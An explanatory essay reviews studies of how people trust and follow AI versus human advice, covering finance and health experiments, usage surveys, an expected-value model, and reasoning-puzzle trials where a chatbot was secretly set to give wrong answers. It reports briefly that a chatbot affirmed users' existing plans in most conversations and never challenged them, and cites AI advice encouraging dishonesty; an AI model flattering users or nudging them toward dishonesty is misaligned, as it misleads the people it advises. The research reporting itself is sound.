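Another explanation from the researchers, Antipov reports, is that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a particular recommendation. If so, many survey respondents classed as distrusting AI have no specific doubt that would make them discount its advice. The researchers didn't test whether the AI's recommendations were accurate or profitable, so participants may have been right to follow them.

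### Cases where the source did matter

Larkin and colleagues found in 2021 that advice from human experts influenced people more than advice from AI did, according to *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?*, an account of the research by the University of Michigan's Erb Institute. In one of their studies, participants imagined having either a tumour that might spread or stay harmless, or a portfolio full of oil and gas companies that renewable energy firms might soon outperform. They said whether they would act at once, by having surgery or rebalancing the portfolio, or wait a year. They then received advice from a human expert or an AI and could revise their answer.

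Participants moved further towards the human expert's advice than the AI's in both the health and financial scenarios, whether the advice was to act or to wait. They also moved further towards the medical expert than the financial one, and said they trusted medical professionals more. They responded similarly to the AI in both scenarios, so the gap between human and AI was wider in health because people deferred more to the human expert. This suggests that trust can affect how much weight people give to advice, at least when the trusted adviser is a doctor.

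The decisions were hypothetical, though, and the study predates ChatGPT. The researchers described the AI as an advanced computer system that could make recommendations without human input or supervision, so participants may have pictured something quite different from a chatbot that explains its reasoning and answers questions.

A master's dissertation by Roberts at the London School of Economics, on the same subject as Musso and Kappes's work, poses a greater problem for them. In a judge-advisor experiment, 384 people received investment advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI. They gave more weight to the advice labelled as human, but only when it was to invest less. Raising the stakes made no difference. A general distrust of AI should have reduced the weight of its advice whether it was to invest more or less, so the cause may be more specific. For example, people may take a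 warning more seriously when they think it comes from a person.

Two other experiments show that the name on a piece of advice can change what people think of it. In *AI aversion?*, Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2026) gave 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21 two mental health questions that young people had sent to an anonymous online help service. Each question came with one answer by ChatGPT and one by a health professional. Participants who didn't know who had written the answers rated ChatGPT's higher on relevance, clarity, usefulness and validation (roughly, how understood the answer would make someone feel). Those who did know favoured the professionals' answers and rated them significantly higher on validation. The researchers assigned participants to the groups at random and showed both groups the same answers, so the difference came from knowing the author.

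Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. They varied the content of the advice and, between groups, whether it was labelled as coming from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the advice more credible when it was labelled as coming from the human nurse.

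The content of the advice mattered about as much as its label, and sometimes more. In two of the conversations, about cholesterol and chest discomfort, some participants saw accurate advice that matched common expectations, such as going straight to the emergency room. Others saw accurate advice that went against them, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. People found the intuitive advice more credible, especially for chest discomfort. This is a little worrying, because people who judge advice by whether it sounds sensible will accept plausible mistakes and reject accurate advice that surprises them.

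Neither experiment measured what people did with advice about their own problems. The Norwegian participants rated answers to strangers' questions, and the Americans judged whether a fictional patient should take the advice. Someone might rate an answer half a point lower because of its label and still be willing to act on it.

### Choosing an adviser and weighing the advice

Distrust may affect which adviser people choose more than how they weigh advice they have already seen, which would reconcile these results. Merkle (2025) found this split in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*. In three experiments, 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, and their payments depended on their decisions. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose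 their adviser, a majority picked the professional.

ChatGPT and the professional wrote their own recommendations, so the experiment is a poor test of the effect of labels, because ChatGPT's advice may have been more persuasive. But it does show that most participants couldn't predict which advice they would want to follow. Merkle suggests that people are unsure what an AI can do until they see its recommendations. ChatGPT's advantage also shrank when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way, because the results distracted them from the quality of the advice.

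This explanation makes sense because people have different information at each stage. Before the person with the rash asks anyone, they know only that one adviser is a chatbot and the other is a doctor, so they choose based on their general opinion of each. Once the chatbot has replied, they can also judge its explanation. If it says that dermatitis often appears under a new watch strap, and they are wearing one, their general opinion of chatbots may have little effect on whether they believe it.

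The same split appeared in research on forecasting before chatbots became common. In *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022), people received advice by default from a human expert, an algorithm or a combination of the two. They revised only about half of their forecasts, even though the advice would have made the forecasts more accurate on average, and the source made no difference to how far they updated. Yet when they had to state a preference, they preferred the combination. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports that such preferences do not predict whether or how people use the advice. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (Harvey and De Baets, 2025) points out that a long-standing conflict between forecasting studies could have arisen because some measured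 preferences and others measured advice-taking.

But this explanation can't account for every result. Larkin's and Roberts's participants still favoured the human when they were weighing advice rather than choosing an adviser. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* separates people who only evaluate advice from people who have to decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the source stops mattering once people have the advice. Distrust seems to consistently affect which adviser people choose, but only sometimes how much weight they give the advice.

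Even if distrust affected only which adviser people choose, it would still reduce an AI's total influence, because people would ask it for advice less often.

However, that protection depends on having a choice. Musso and Kappes assigned advisers at random, so many participants who wanted a human got an AI. Someone who wants a doctor but can't see one for two weeks is in a similar position. If they turn to a chatbot because of the wait, these experiments suggest that their distrust may not do much to reduce its influence on them.

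### Who the human adviser is

The studies also compare AI with very different kinds of people. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, recruited ordinary members of the public through Prolific as both decision-makers and advisers. They entered them in a lottery for £97, which the winner would split with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Some decision-makers discussed the split in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, about 420 of them decision-makers and the rest advisers.

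Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 82% of people who talked to the AI would have rated it above the average rating for human advisers. Participants also found the AI more rational and convincing.

This doesn't contradict the surveys in which people trust professionals more. The human advisers had no particular expertise in charity or money. They typed an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI, and were far less likely to share facts or give reasons for a recommendation. Many people would probably trust a talkative, well-informed chatbot more than a stranger who says little, but they might still trust a doctor or a financial adviser more than either.

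Maier and colleagues told participants truthfully whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a human believed it. The trust result held among the participants who believed what they were told.

The human adviser's expertise therefore explains much about the ratings but less about whose advice people follow, as three further studies help to show. In a University of Bayreuth (2026) study, about 3,700 people chose between fictional savings plans, and AI moved their choices more than human financial advisers did, whether the advice was good or bad. Telling participants that a chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice did not measurably reduce its influence. A student thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, used a game about trusting another player and found no significant difference in how often people took advice from ChatGPT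 and from another participant. Time pressure made no significant difference either. Dolan (2026), in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*, describes an experiment in which people were far more willing to accept financial advice from a romantic partner than from an AI.

| Research | Human adviser | Decision | Whose advice people followed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkin and colleagues, described by the Erb Institute | Medical or financial expert | Hypothetical surgery or investment | The human's |
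| Merkle | Financial professional | Investment with real payments | The AI's |
| University of Bayreuth | Financial adviser | Fictional savings plan | The AI's |
| *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* | Another participant | Trust game | No significant difference |
| Experiment described by Dolan | Romantic partner | Hypothetical investment | The human's |

The adviser's expertise doesn't explain the disagreement. If it did, experts would have had more influence than the AI and laypeople less, but the AI had more influence than financial professionals in two studies and about as much as a fellow participant in another. A romantic partner had more influence than the AI despite having no special knowledge of investing, apparently because people felt that a partner cared about them. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman named benevolence as one of the grounds of trust in 1995, and it may be harder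 for a chatbot to match than competence.

The age of the studies may matter more than the expertise of the human. Larkin's team published in 2021, while the two studies in which AI beat financial professionals are from 2025 and 2026. Larkin's participants were given a description of a computer system, whereas Merkle's read real recommendations from ChatGPT. The subject may matter too, because Larkin's participants deferred most to doctors and the newer experiments are mostly about money. None of the experiments in the table compared an AI with a doctor on a real medical decision that the participant had to make, so they don't show whether people who treat a chatbot and a financial adviser as equals would do the same with a chatbot and an oncologist.

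### Decisions that leave little room for advice

People in the lottery experiment trusted the AI far more than the human advisers, but the AI didn't have a clearly larger effect on donations. People gave an average of £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a human and £30.4 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant.

In Musso and Kappes's experiments, lower trust in AI didn't reduce its influence. The advice clearly had an effect, since participants in the investment game moved 43% of the way towards it. In the lottery experiment, higher trust in AI didn't increase its influence, but neither adviser shifted the average much from where it was without advice, so the experiment can't show whether trust makes advice more effective.

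People seem to have largely decided how much to give before the conversation. Maier and colleagues asked those who were about to receive advice how much they planned to donate, and their answers accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in final donations that the type of adviser didn't explain. How much of a windfall to give away depends on a person's values and finances, which an adviser can hardly change in four or five minutes. A person choosing between unfamiliar investments has much less knowledge to base a decision on and more reason to listen to advice.

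The AI and human advisers also suggested similar amounts, averaging £36.7 and £35.9 respectively. Even if people had followed every suggestion exactly, the two groups' donations would have been hard to tell apart. The AI suggested an amount in 64% of conversations, compared with 33% for the humans. But it also affirmed the person's existing plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans, and never openly challenged it.

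The AI behaved very differently when it had no participant to agree with. When asked the donation question directly 20 times, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. An AI that argued for that answer in the conversations would have provided a much better test, because people would have had to decide whether to follow a trusted adviser's recommendation when it differed from what they had planned.

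The advice could also have changed individual donations without changing the mean, for example if it led one person to give £20 more and another to give £20 less. And the experiment wasn't large enough to rule out a moderate effect on the mean. People who talked to the AI gave an average of £4.6 less than people who had no advice, and the test statistic implies a 95% interval from about £10 less to £1 more. The study's own Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence that AI advice had no effect (a Bayes factor of 2.4, meaning the data were 2.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one). The evidence that human and AI advice led to the same donations was somewhat stronger, with a Bayes factor of 5.2.

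Advice can have more influence on other moral decisions. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues (2024) in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI. They also cite Babin and Chauhan (2026), who found that people in economic games preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it than after AI advice. The source may have mattered less to people in the dishonesty experiment because the advice gave them an excuse to do something that earned them money.

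## Why do people turn to AI when they trust professionals more?

If distrust mainly affects which adviser people choose, then people who trust professionals more should mostly choose professionals. But the choice also depends on what it takes to reach each adviser, and a chatbot takes almost nothing. A simple model of the choice is:

**expected value = (chance of a right answer × benefit) − (chance of a wrong answer × loss) − cost of access**

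The benefit is what a person gains by following right advice, and the loss is what they suffer by following wrong advice. The cost of access covers fees, travel, waiting and embarrassment, all in money terms. Trust comes in through the chances, because someone who trusts a professional more expects the professional to be right more often. (Trust in an adviser's goodwill matters too, but the model leaves it out.)

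### When the chatbot is the better choice

Suppose right advice would be worth £400 to someone. The AI is right 70% of the time and free. The professional is right 95% of the time but costs £200 in fees and delay. If following wrong advice would cost the person £100, the two are worth:

**AI: 0.70 × £400 − 0.30 × £100 − £0 = £250**

**professional: 0.95 × £400 − 0.05 × £100 − £200 = £175**

The AI is the better choice by £75, even though it is wrong six times as often as the professional. If the loss is £1,000, the professional is the better choice by £150.

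| Loss from wrong advice | Value of asking the AI | Value of asking the professional |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | £250 | £175 |
| £400 | £160 | £160 |
| £1,000 | −£20 | £130 |

The choice flips at a loss of £400. More generally, the professional is the better choice when

**difference in accuracy × (benefit + loss) > difference in cost of access**

Here the difference in accuracy is 0.25 and the difference in cost is £200, so the benefit and loss together have to exceed £800.

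If the professional's fee and delay came to less than £100, the professional would be the better choice however small the loss. Raising the AI's accuracy from 70% to 85% would make the AI the better choice for losses up to £1,600. Trust-reliance gaps could therefore become more common as chatbots improve, even if everyone still believes, correctly, that professionals are more accurate.

Most questions people have about their health or money are minor, so someone who trusts professionals more could still sensibly follow a chatbot's advice every week and see a doctor only for the rare serious problem. The habit becomes a mistake if they follow the chatbot on the serious problem too. In the AI Security Institute trial, there was little sign that people followed a chatbot's advice less when the stakes were higher.

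In the model, people also know how much they stand to lose, but in practice they often don't. Suppose a wrong answer from the chatbot will cost £100 if the rash is harmless and £1,000 if it is serious. The average loss from a wrong answer reaches £400 once there is a one-in-three chance that the rash is serious, and at that point the professional is as good a choice as the AI. But a person who can't tell dermatitis from something worse has no good way to judge whether the chance is one in three or one in three hundred, and judging that is part of a doctor's job.

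### When there is no professional to ask

When no professional is available at all, the alternative to AI advice is no advice. If going without advice is worth £0, because the person gains and loses nothing, the AI is worth following as long as the loss from wrong advice is below about £933.

At a loss of £600, for example, the AI is worth £100 and the professional £150. Someone who can see the professional is better off doing so, but someone who can't is £100 better off following the AI than doing nothing. It can therefore make sense for two people with the same problem and the same opinion of chatbots to act differently.

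At a loss of £1,000, following the AI is worth −£20, so the person should ignore it and do nothing, provided that doing nothing is harmless. If the misery and lost sleep from an untreated rash would be as bad for them as losing £50, following the AI would be better.

People can also ask both a chatbot and a doctor. Asking the chatbot first is free, and they can still keep their appointment, so it does harm only if the answer changes what they do next, for example if they cancel the appointment.

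### Price, waiting and dismissal by clinicians

People gave their reasons for using AI for health in two US polls. Gallup and West Health, a nonprofit group concerned with ageing and healthcare costs, surveyed 5,660 adults in late 2025. They put twelve possible reasons to those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, and West Health published the results in *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026). KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 adults and asked the 458 who had used AI for health in the past year which reasons were major ones.

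| Reason for using AI | West Health: a reason | KFF: a major reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted quick answers | 71% | 65% |
| Wanted to look things up before seeing a provider (West Health) or deciding whether to see one (KFF) | 59% | 41% |
| Wanted help outside business hours | 42% | not asked |
| Did not want to pay for a visit | 27% | not asked |
| Could not pay for a visit | 14% | 19% |
| Had no time to make an appointment | 21% | not asked |
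| Could not access a provider (West Health), or had no regular provider or could not get an appointment (KFF) | 16% | 18% |
| Had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider | 21% | not asked |
| Was too embarrassed to talk to a person (West Health), or was more comfortable looking things up privately (KFF) | 18% | 36% |

Far more people said they turned to AI for quick answers than because they couldn't see a professional. But some of those who wanted quick answers may also have faced an access barrier, such as a two-week wait for a doctor, while others may have had questions they would never have booked an appointment for, such as whether they can take ibuprofen with coffee.

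The two answers about paying match the two versions of the model. The 27% who didn't want to pay could presumably have seen a doctor but decided it wasn't worth the price. The 14% who couldn't pay were choosing between AI and nothing, or at least nothing as good as a doctor. People could give several reasons, so adding the percentages doesn't give the share who faced some barrier.

Low-income users were much more likely to cite cost as a reason for using AI, and younger users were more likely to cite poor access to care. In the West Health survey, 32% of users earning under $24,000 a year said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was not having a regular provider or an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. The subgroups were small, but a difference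 that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Feeling dismissed by a clinician differs from the other barriers because it may also lower trust in clinicians. Someone whose doctor dismissed their pain for years might now trust a chatbot more than doctors. If so, there is no gap between their trust and their reliance when they follow the chatbot's advice.

Some users also think more highly of AI than the usual explanation for the gap between trust and use assumes. In KFF's poll, 65% of users said the reliability of AI's information, which they considered equal to a provider's, was at least a minor reason for using it, though only 18% called it a major reason.

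The West Health survey counts AI tools built into web searches, such as Google's summaries, as "using AI," along with chatbots. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports that 55% of users had used these search tools and 61% had used general chatbots. People who search for a symptom and read the summary at the top of the results have not really chosen AI over a doctor.

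### How many people never saw a clinician afterwards

In KFF's poll, 42% of people who had used AI for physical health didn't follow up with a doctor or other provider, and 58% of those who had used it for mental health didn't follow up with a professional. Medical Economics' *1 in 3 adults now turn to AI for health advice* (2026) described these people as patients who "stop at the chatbot".

The 42% includes anyone who asked how much protein is in an egg, so it does not show how many people skipped care they needed. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* asked the stricter question of whether people had skipped seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what they got from AI. Of recent users, 14% said yes.

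These people did rely on AI, though some of them probably saved themselves a pointless trip.

West Health also states that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider", which seems too high for a single month. The 84% appears to be the share who answered no when asked whether they had skipped a visit, which would include people who had no reason to see a doctor.

The projection that 14 million Americans skipped a visit is also doubtful. If 14 million is 14% of recent users, there are about 100 million recent users, but West Health estimates that just over 66 million adults have ever used AI for health. The two totals probably come from questions that defined use differently. With 66 million users, 14% would be about 9 million people.

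### Nights and long distances

Chatbot records show when people ask for advice, without relying on the reasons they give. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten US health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside 8am to 5pm, and treats this as a sign that people need help when clinics are closed.

But clinics are closed for 15 of the 24 hours in a day, so 63% of conversations would fall outside clinic hours if people asked at random times. Sleep would lower that share, which makes the 70% figure more notable, but daytime work would raise it. A better test would be whether health questions are more concentrated in the evening than questions about recipes or spreadsheets.

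In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. Questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing made up a larger share of these conversations in the evening and at night than in the morning, while academic research and medical paperwork made up a smaller share.

This is partly because questions about people's own hearts become a larger share of the total when students stop writing essays about the heart, even if the number of personal questions stays the same. The Microsoft researchers also suggest that emotional questions rise because people's moods tend to get worse over the day, people have more time to think in the evening, and professionals are harder to reach then. The records can't show how much each of these contributes.

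OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. This shows that people in remote places use ChatGPT for health, but it doesn't show whether distance makes them use it more. Testing that would require comparing the number of messages per person with the number in similar places that have a hospital.

### Embarrassment

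The causal evidence is better for embarrassment than for distance from a hospital, because researchers can vary embarrassment much more easily in an experiment. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So of the MIT Sloan School of Management with Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago.

In one study, 965 people imagined having a problem such as heavy credit card debt. Some read that the cause was beyond their control, such as unavoidable medical bills, and others that it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. They then said whether they would rather explain the problem to a human or an AI. Most chose the AI if the cause was embarrassing and the human if it was not.

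Another experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent each adviser seemed. Either a very embarrassing problem or a very competent AI was enough to make people choose the AI. From this, So and colleagues conclude that people weigh an adviser's competence against the risk of being judged. This is the expected-value model, with embarrassment as the barrier to getting advice.

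This is good evidence that embarrassment can cause people to prefer an adviser they consider less competent. However, it concerns whom people would tell about an imaginary problem, and they might behave differently with a real one. It also doesn't show whether they would act on the AI's advice.

In the third experiment, participants described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own to a human or an AI, and earned more for disclosing more. They justified their behaviour 33% of the time to a human and 15% to an AI.

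Embarrassment could also make a doctor's answer less accurate. A doctor who is right 95% of the time with the full story may do much worse when a patient leaves out the awkward part. If the patient tells the chatbot everything, the doctor's advantage in accuracy could be smaller than the patient's trust suggests.

### Students who trusted their teachers and asked the AI

The most direct description of a gap between trust and reliance comes from *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026), a small study based on long interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. The interviews were about explanations of basic electronics, such as what a diode's "bias" means. The researchers chose this subject because the students would know enough to follow the explanations but not enough to judge all of them confidently.

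The students compared pairs of explanations, one from a human source and one from an AI. Some explanations were correct, and others contained common learner mistakes. The students saw no labels at first. In the next two rounds, the labels were accurate in one and swapped in the other, in random order. After each pair, the students said which explanation they preferred and how confident they were, while thinking aloud.

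In the interviews, students said they trusted instructors and teaching assistants more than AI, because the staff knew the subject and had seen where students go wrong. But the students avoided asking them because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance. One student who praised the assistants' knowledge added, "I don't want to bother them."

The students doubted the AI, citing made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but used it because it was private and always available. One knew that it made mistakes but used it to check things without being judged, and admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." Another called it "terrible at math" but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

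The last two students illustrate different parts of the model. The one who wanted privacy could have asked a teaching assistant but found that too socially uncomfortable. The one stuck at 2am had no teaching assistant available, so the alternative to asking an AI was to stay stuck. A student in that position could reasonably distrust an AI's mathematics and still ask it, especially if they can test the answer by working through the problem.

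Pal and colleagues conclude that judgments of competence shape trust, that accessibility and social costs shape reliance, and that the two may operate independently. The quotations support the claim that access matters, but "independently" probably goes too far. In the expected-value model, easier access can outweigh lower accuracy, though accuracy still matters. A student who expected the AI to be wrong nine times out of ten would have little reason to ask it, even if it were always available.

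The study is also very small. All eight participants were graduate students in one field, recruited through class forums and referrals. The evidence for the gap is what they said about their own habits, and the researchers didn't record how often they asked an AI or a teacher, or what they did with the answers. The study shows that the gap exists in some people and gives a believable explanation for it, but it can't show how common the gap is.

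### Chatbots as emotional support

Larger interview studies of people who use chatbots for emotional support describe similar reasons. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 people in the US who already used chatbots at least weekly for their mental or emotional health, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks.

Several people had lost access to therapy or never had it. They described months-long waiting lists, unreliable insurance, and losing their therapists when they moved or changed jobs. One couldn't afford $200, or even a reduced rate from BetterHelp, an online therapy company. Others had friends they could have talked to but didn't want to be a burden, or felt judged by people even when they knew nobody was judging them.

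Many participants kept using the chatbot even though they worried about becoming dependent on it or about it agreeing with them too readily. Vecchione and colleagues argue that what looks like over-reliance may result from a lack of other support. Their argument holds for the choice between a chatbot and nothing, but a person who is better off with the chatbot can still follow some bad advice from it.

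Most of these participants began using a chatbot for work, study or planning, not as a substitute for therapy, and drifted into talking about their lives, often without noticing. Their lack of a therapist may better explain why they continued than why they started.

For *Generative Confidants* (2026), Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine collected 92 diary entries from 24 frequent users, most of them young and living in the UK, and interviewed them all. Every participant mentioned convenience, and 17 mentioned feeling safer from being judged or having their secrets passed on. Most also said they didn't fully trust the answers and decided for themselves what to accept.

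Volpato and colleagues did not identify price as a main motivation, perhaps because the NHS offers free talking therapy in the UK. All 24 participants also said the chatbot gave them useful information suited to their situation, so they weren't using it only because it was available.

Using a chatbot can also be socially uncomfortable. Thirteen participants described stigma or conflict over using AI for emotional support, and one said it would be embarrassing if other people saw the conversations.

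Both studies recruited people who already used chatbots in this way, which left out anyone who couldn't afford therapy and called their sister instead or went without. The interviews can show how barriers led some people to rely on chatbots, but not whether people who face barriers rely on chatbots more than people who don't.

### Do access barriers cause reliance?

The polls and interviews mostly report people's own explanations, and people are often wrong about why they do things. Comparing people with and without a barrier to professional care is a better test. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Insurance made no difference to whether people used AI for physical health advice.

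If the cost of care were a major cause of AI use, uninsured people should use AI more for physical health as well as mental health. Age alone should also produce a difference, because uninsured people are younger on average and younger people use AI more. The poll was too small to rule out a modest difference for physical health, but its result counts against a large one. Uninsured people's greater use of AI for mental health fits the idea that barriers to care matter, although age may explain part of it.

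Barriers may also push people away from doctors without pushing them towards AI in particular. In a later KFF poll, people who used social media for health cited cost or the lack of a regular provider as a major reason about as often as AI users had.

The closest thing to an experiment on waiting comes from customer service. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) had participants choose between waiting in line for a live agent, who always solved the problem, and going straight to a chatbot, which sometimes failed and passed them to an agent. Each participant made 33 choices and then had to sit through three of them in real time.

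In the short version, going straight to the agent took about 40 seconds. A chatbot that took 20 seconds and worked three times out of four would take 30 seconds on average, because one attempt in four would need another 40 seconds with the agent. Someone who only wanted to save time would choose the chatbot.

People chose the chatbot more when it was faster, failed less often or led to a shorter wait after failing. But where it would have saved time on average, the share choosing it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than it would have been if people cared only about time. Much of this reluctance remained when the researchers removed the words "chatbot" and "live agent", so people seem to dislike a process that might fail and pass them on, whoever runs it. When the waits were twice as long, the chatbot label reduced use further.

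This is evidence that speed and convenience affect the choice, and also that people will give up some convenience to go straight to someone who can solve the problem. But the situation was very different from the rash, because the waits lasted seconds and a failure only wasted time. The researchers also varied the wait for an agent after the chatbot had failed. They did not separately vary the wait for people who went to the agent first, which is the barrier a patient faces when they can't get an appointment for two weeks.

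Some medical surveys vary barriers such as price and waiting time, but only in hypothetical choices. *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening* asked people to choose between screening options that differed in provider, price and waiting time, then scored how much each feature added to an option's appeal. A physician scored 0.21 and an AI −0.15, while free screening scored 0.15 and a €25 payment −0.03. With equal waits, a physician at €25 would score 0.18 and a free AI 0.00, so the payment alone wouldn't lead the average person to choose the AI.

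The provider accounted for 39% of the weight in people's choices and price for 32%, which leaves about 30% for waiting time. Price and waiting time together outweighed the provider. Many people who would pay €25 for a doctor might choose a free, immediate AI instead if the doctor cost €40 and had no appointments for four weeks.

In an Australian study, *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, women would have needed their results 39 days sooner to accept having AI alone read their scans. They were waiting only 14 days at the time, so even immediate results would not have been enough. The expected-value model predicts this kind of reluctance when a wrong answer could mean a missed cancer.

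People may value accuracy much less in other settings. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of similar studies, reports that people would pay $0.08 to $0.26 for each extra percentage point of diagnostic accuracy. At that rate, the professional's 25-point advantage in the worked example would be worth at most $6.50, so even a small fee would send people to the AI. The Australian women, by contrast, would wait another week for five extra points. How much a barrier matters seems to depend heavily on what people think they could lose.

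*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a trial in a clinic where some patients could use a chatbot before seeing a doctor. Only 17% of those offered it did. Patients with access reported that they were less likely to follow the doctor's advice, so having a chatbot can weaken reliance on a professional even when patients are about to see one. To test whether barriers to seeing a doctor cause reliance on AI, researchers would have to vary access to doctors instead, by giving some chatbot users a quick, free appointment.

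## Why do people accept AI answers that are wrong?

A general doubt about AI does little to help people reject a wrong answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash because they can't see a doctor for two weeks can still reject bad advice, but only if they suspect that this particular answer is wrong, can find out whether it is, and have a better option.

Suppose a person believes that chatbots get one health question in five wrong, and that their own guesses are wrong half the time. The chatbot tells them they have dermatitis. Without any sign that this is one of the bad answers, they should think it 80% likely to be right and follow it. The same reasoning applies to every later answer, so they will act on all the wrong ones while believing that a fifth of the answers are wrong. To avoid this, they need some way of telling bad answers from good ones.

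Many people say they look for signs of error in AI answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's output, and 51% said they check selectively. One of them explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." People who check this way will accept wrong answers that seem correct and clear.

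### Following a chatbot on reasoning puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish this from using a tool such as a calculator as part of one's own reasoning.

Researchers tested people on puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

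In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a university laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could open a chatbot, GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

People opened the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Across all puzzles, including those where they didn't open it, people's accuracy was 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People working alone had an accuracy of 45.8%.

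The 80% figure makes the harm look larger than it was. If people opened the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles it got wrong and followed it on 80% of those, they gave its wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles it got wrong. But accuracy fell by only 14 percentage points, so in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they followed a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong anyway. The planted error was the intuitive answer, so the chatbot may often have confirmed a mistake the person was already making. This can't explain why people also followed the chatbot when it was right, because the right answers were counterintuitive.

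It is also unclear how often people "surrendered" in the sense of not thinking. Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever a person followed a wrong answer, but some people may have thought about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, with the odds about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation of extra trust. For someone who would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers, one standard deviation less trust would lower that to roughly 54%.

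This seems to conflict with Musso and Kappes's finding that lower trust didn't reduce an AI's influence on investors. One possible reason is that sceptics can solve a puzzle themselves but can't predict next year's share prices. Shaw and Nave also measured trust after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have raised people's trust in it. Even if trust explains the whole relationship, people with fairly low trust still followed about half the wrong answers they looked at.

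### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In a second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On one puzzle that everyone did without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But it didn't make people follow wrong advice more often (72% with the limit, 75% without).

Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of puzzles right when its answer was correct and 12% when it was wrong. Hurried people with a correct chatbot did much better than unhurried people working alone. But these users chose to open the chatbot, so they may differ from the other participants in other ways.

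In a third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed the AI's right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
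|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback made people more accurate in every column, but wrong chatbot answers still lowered accuracy by about 19 points with payment and feedback, and by about 12 points without them. People who were trying harder would have got more puzzles right alone, so they had more right answers to lose. The size of this difference is uncertain because the no-chatbot figures in the third experiment come from only one puzzle per person.

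People who reject a wrong answer may still not find the right one. Across all three experiments, when people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time. They rejected it and got the puzzle right 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the other 7%.

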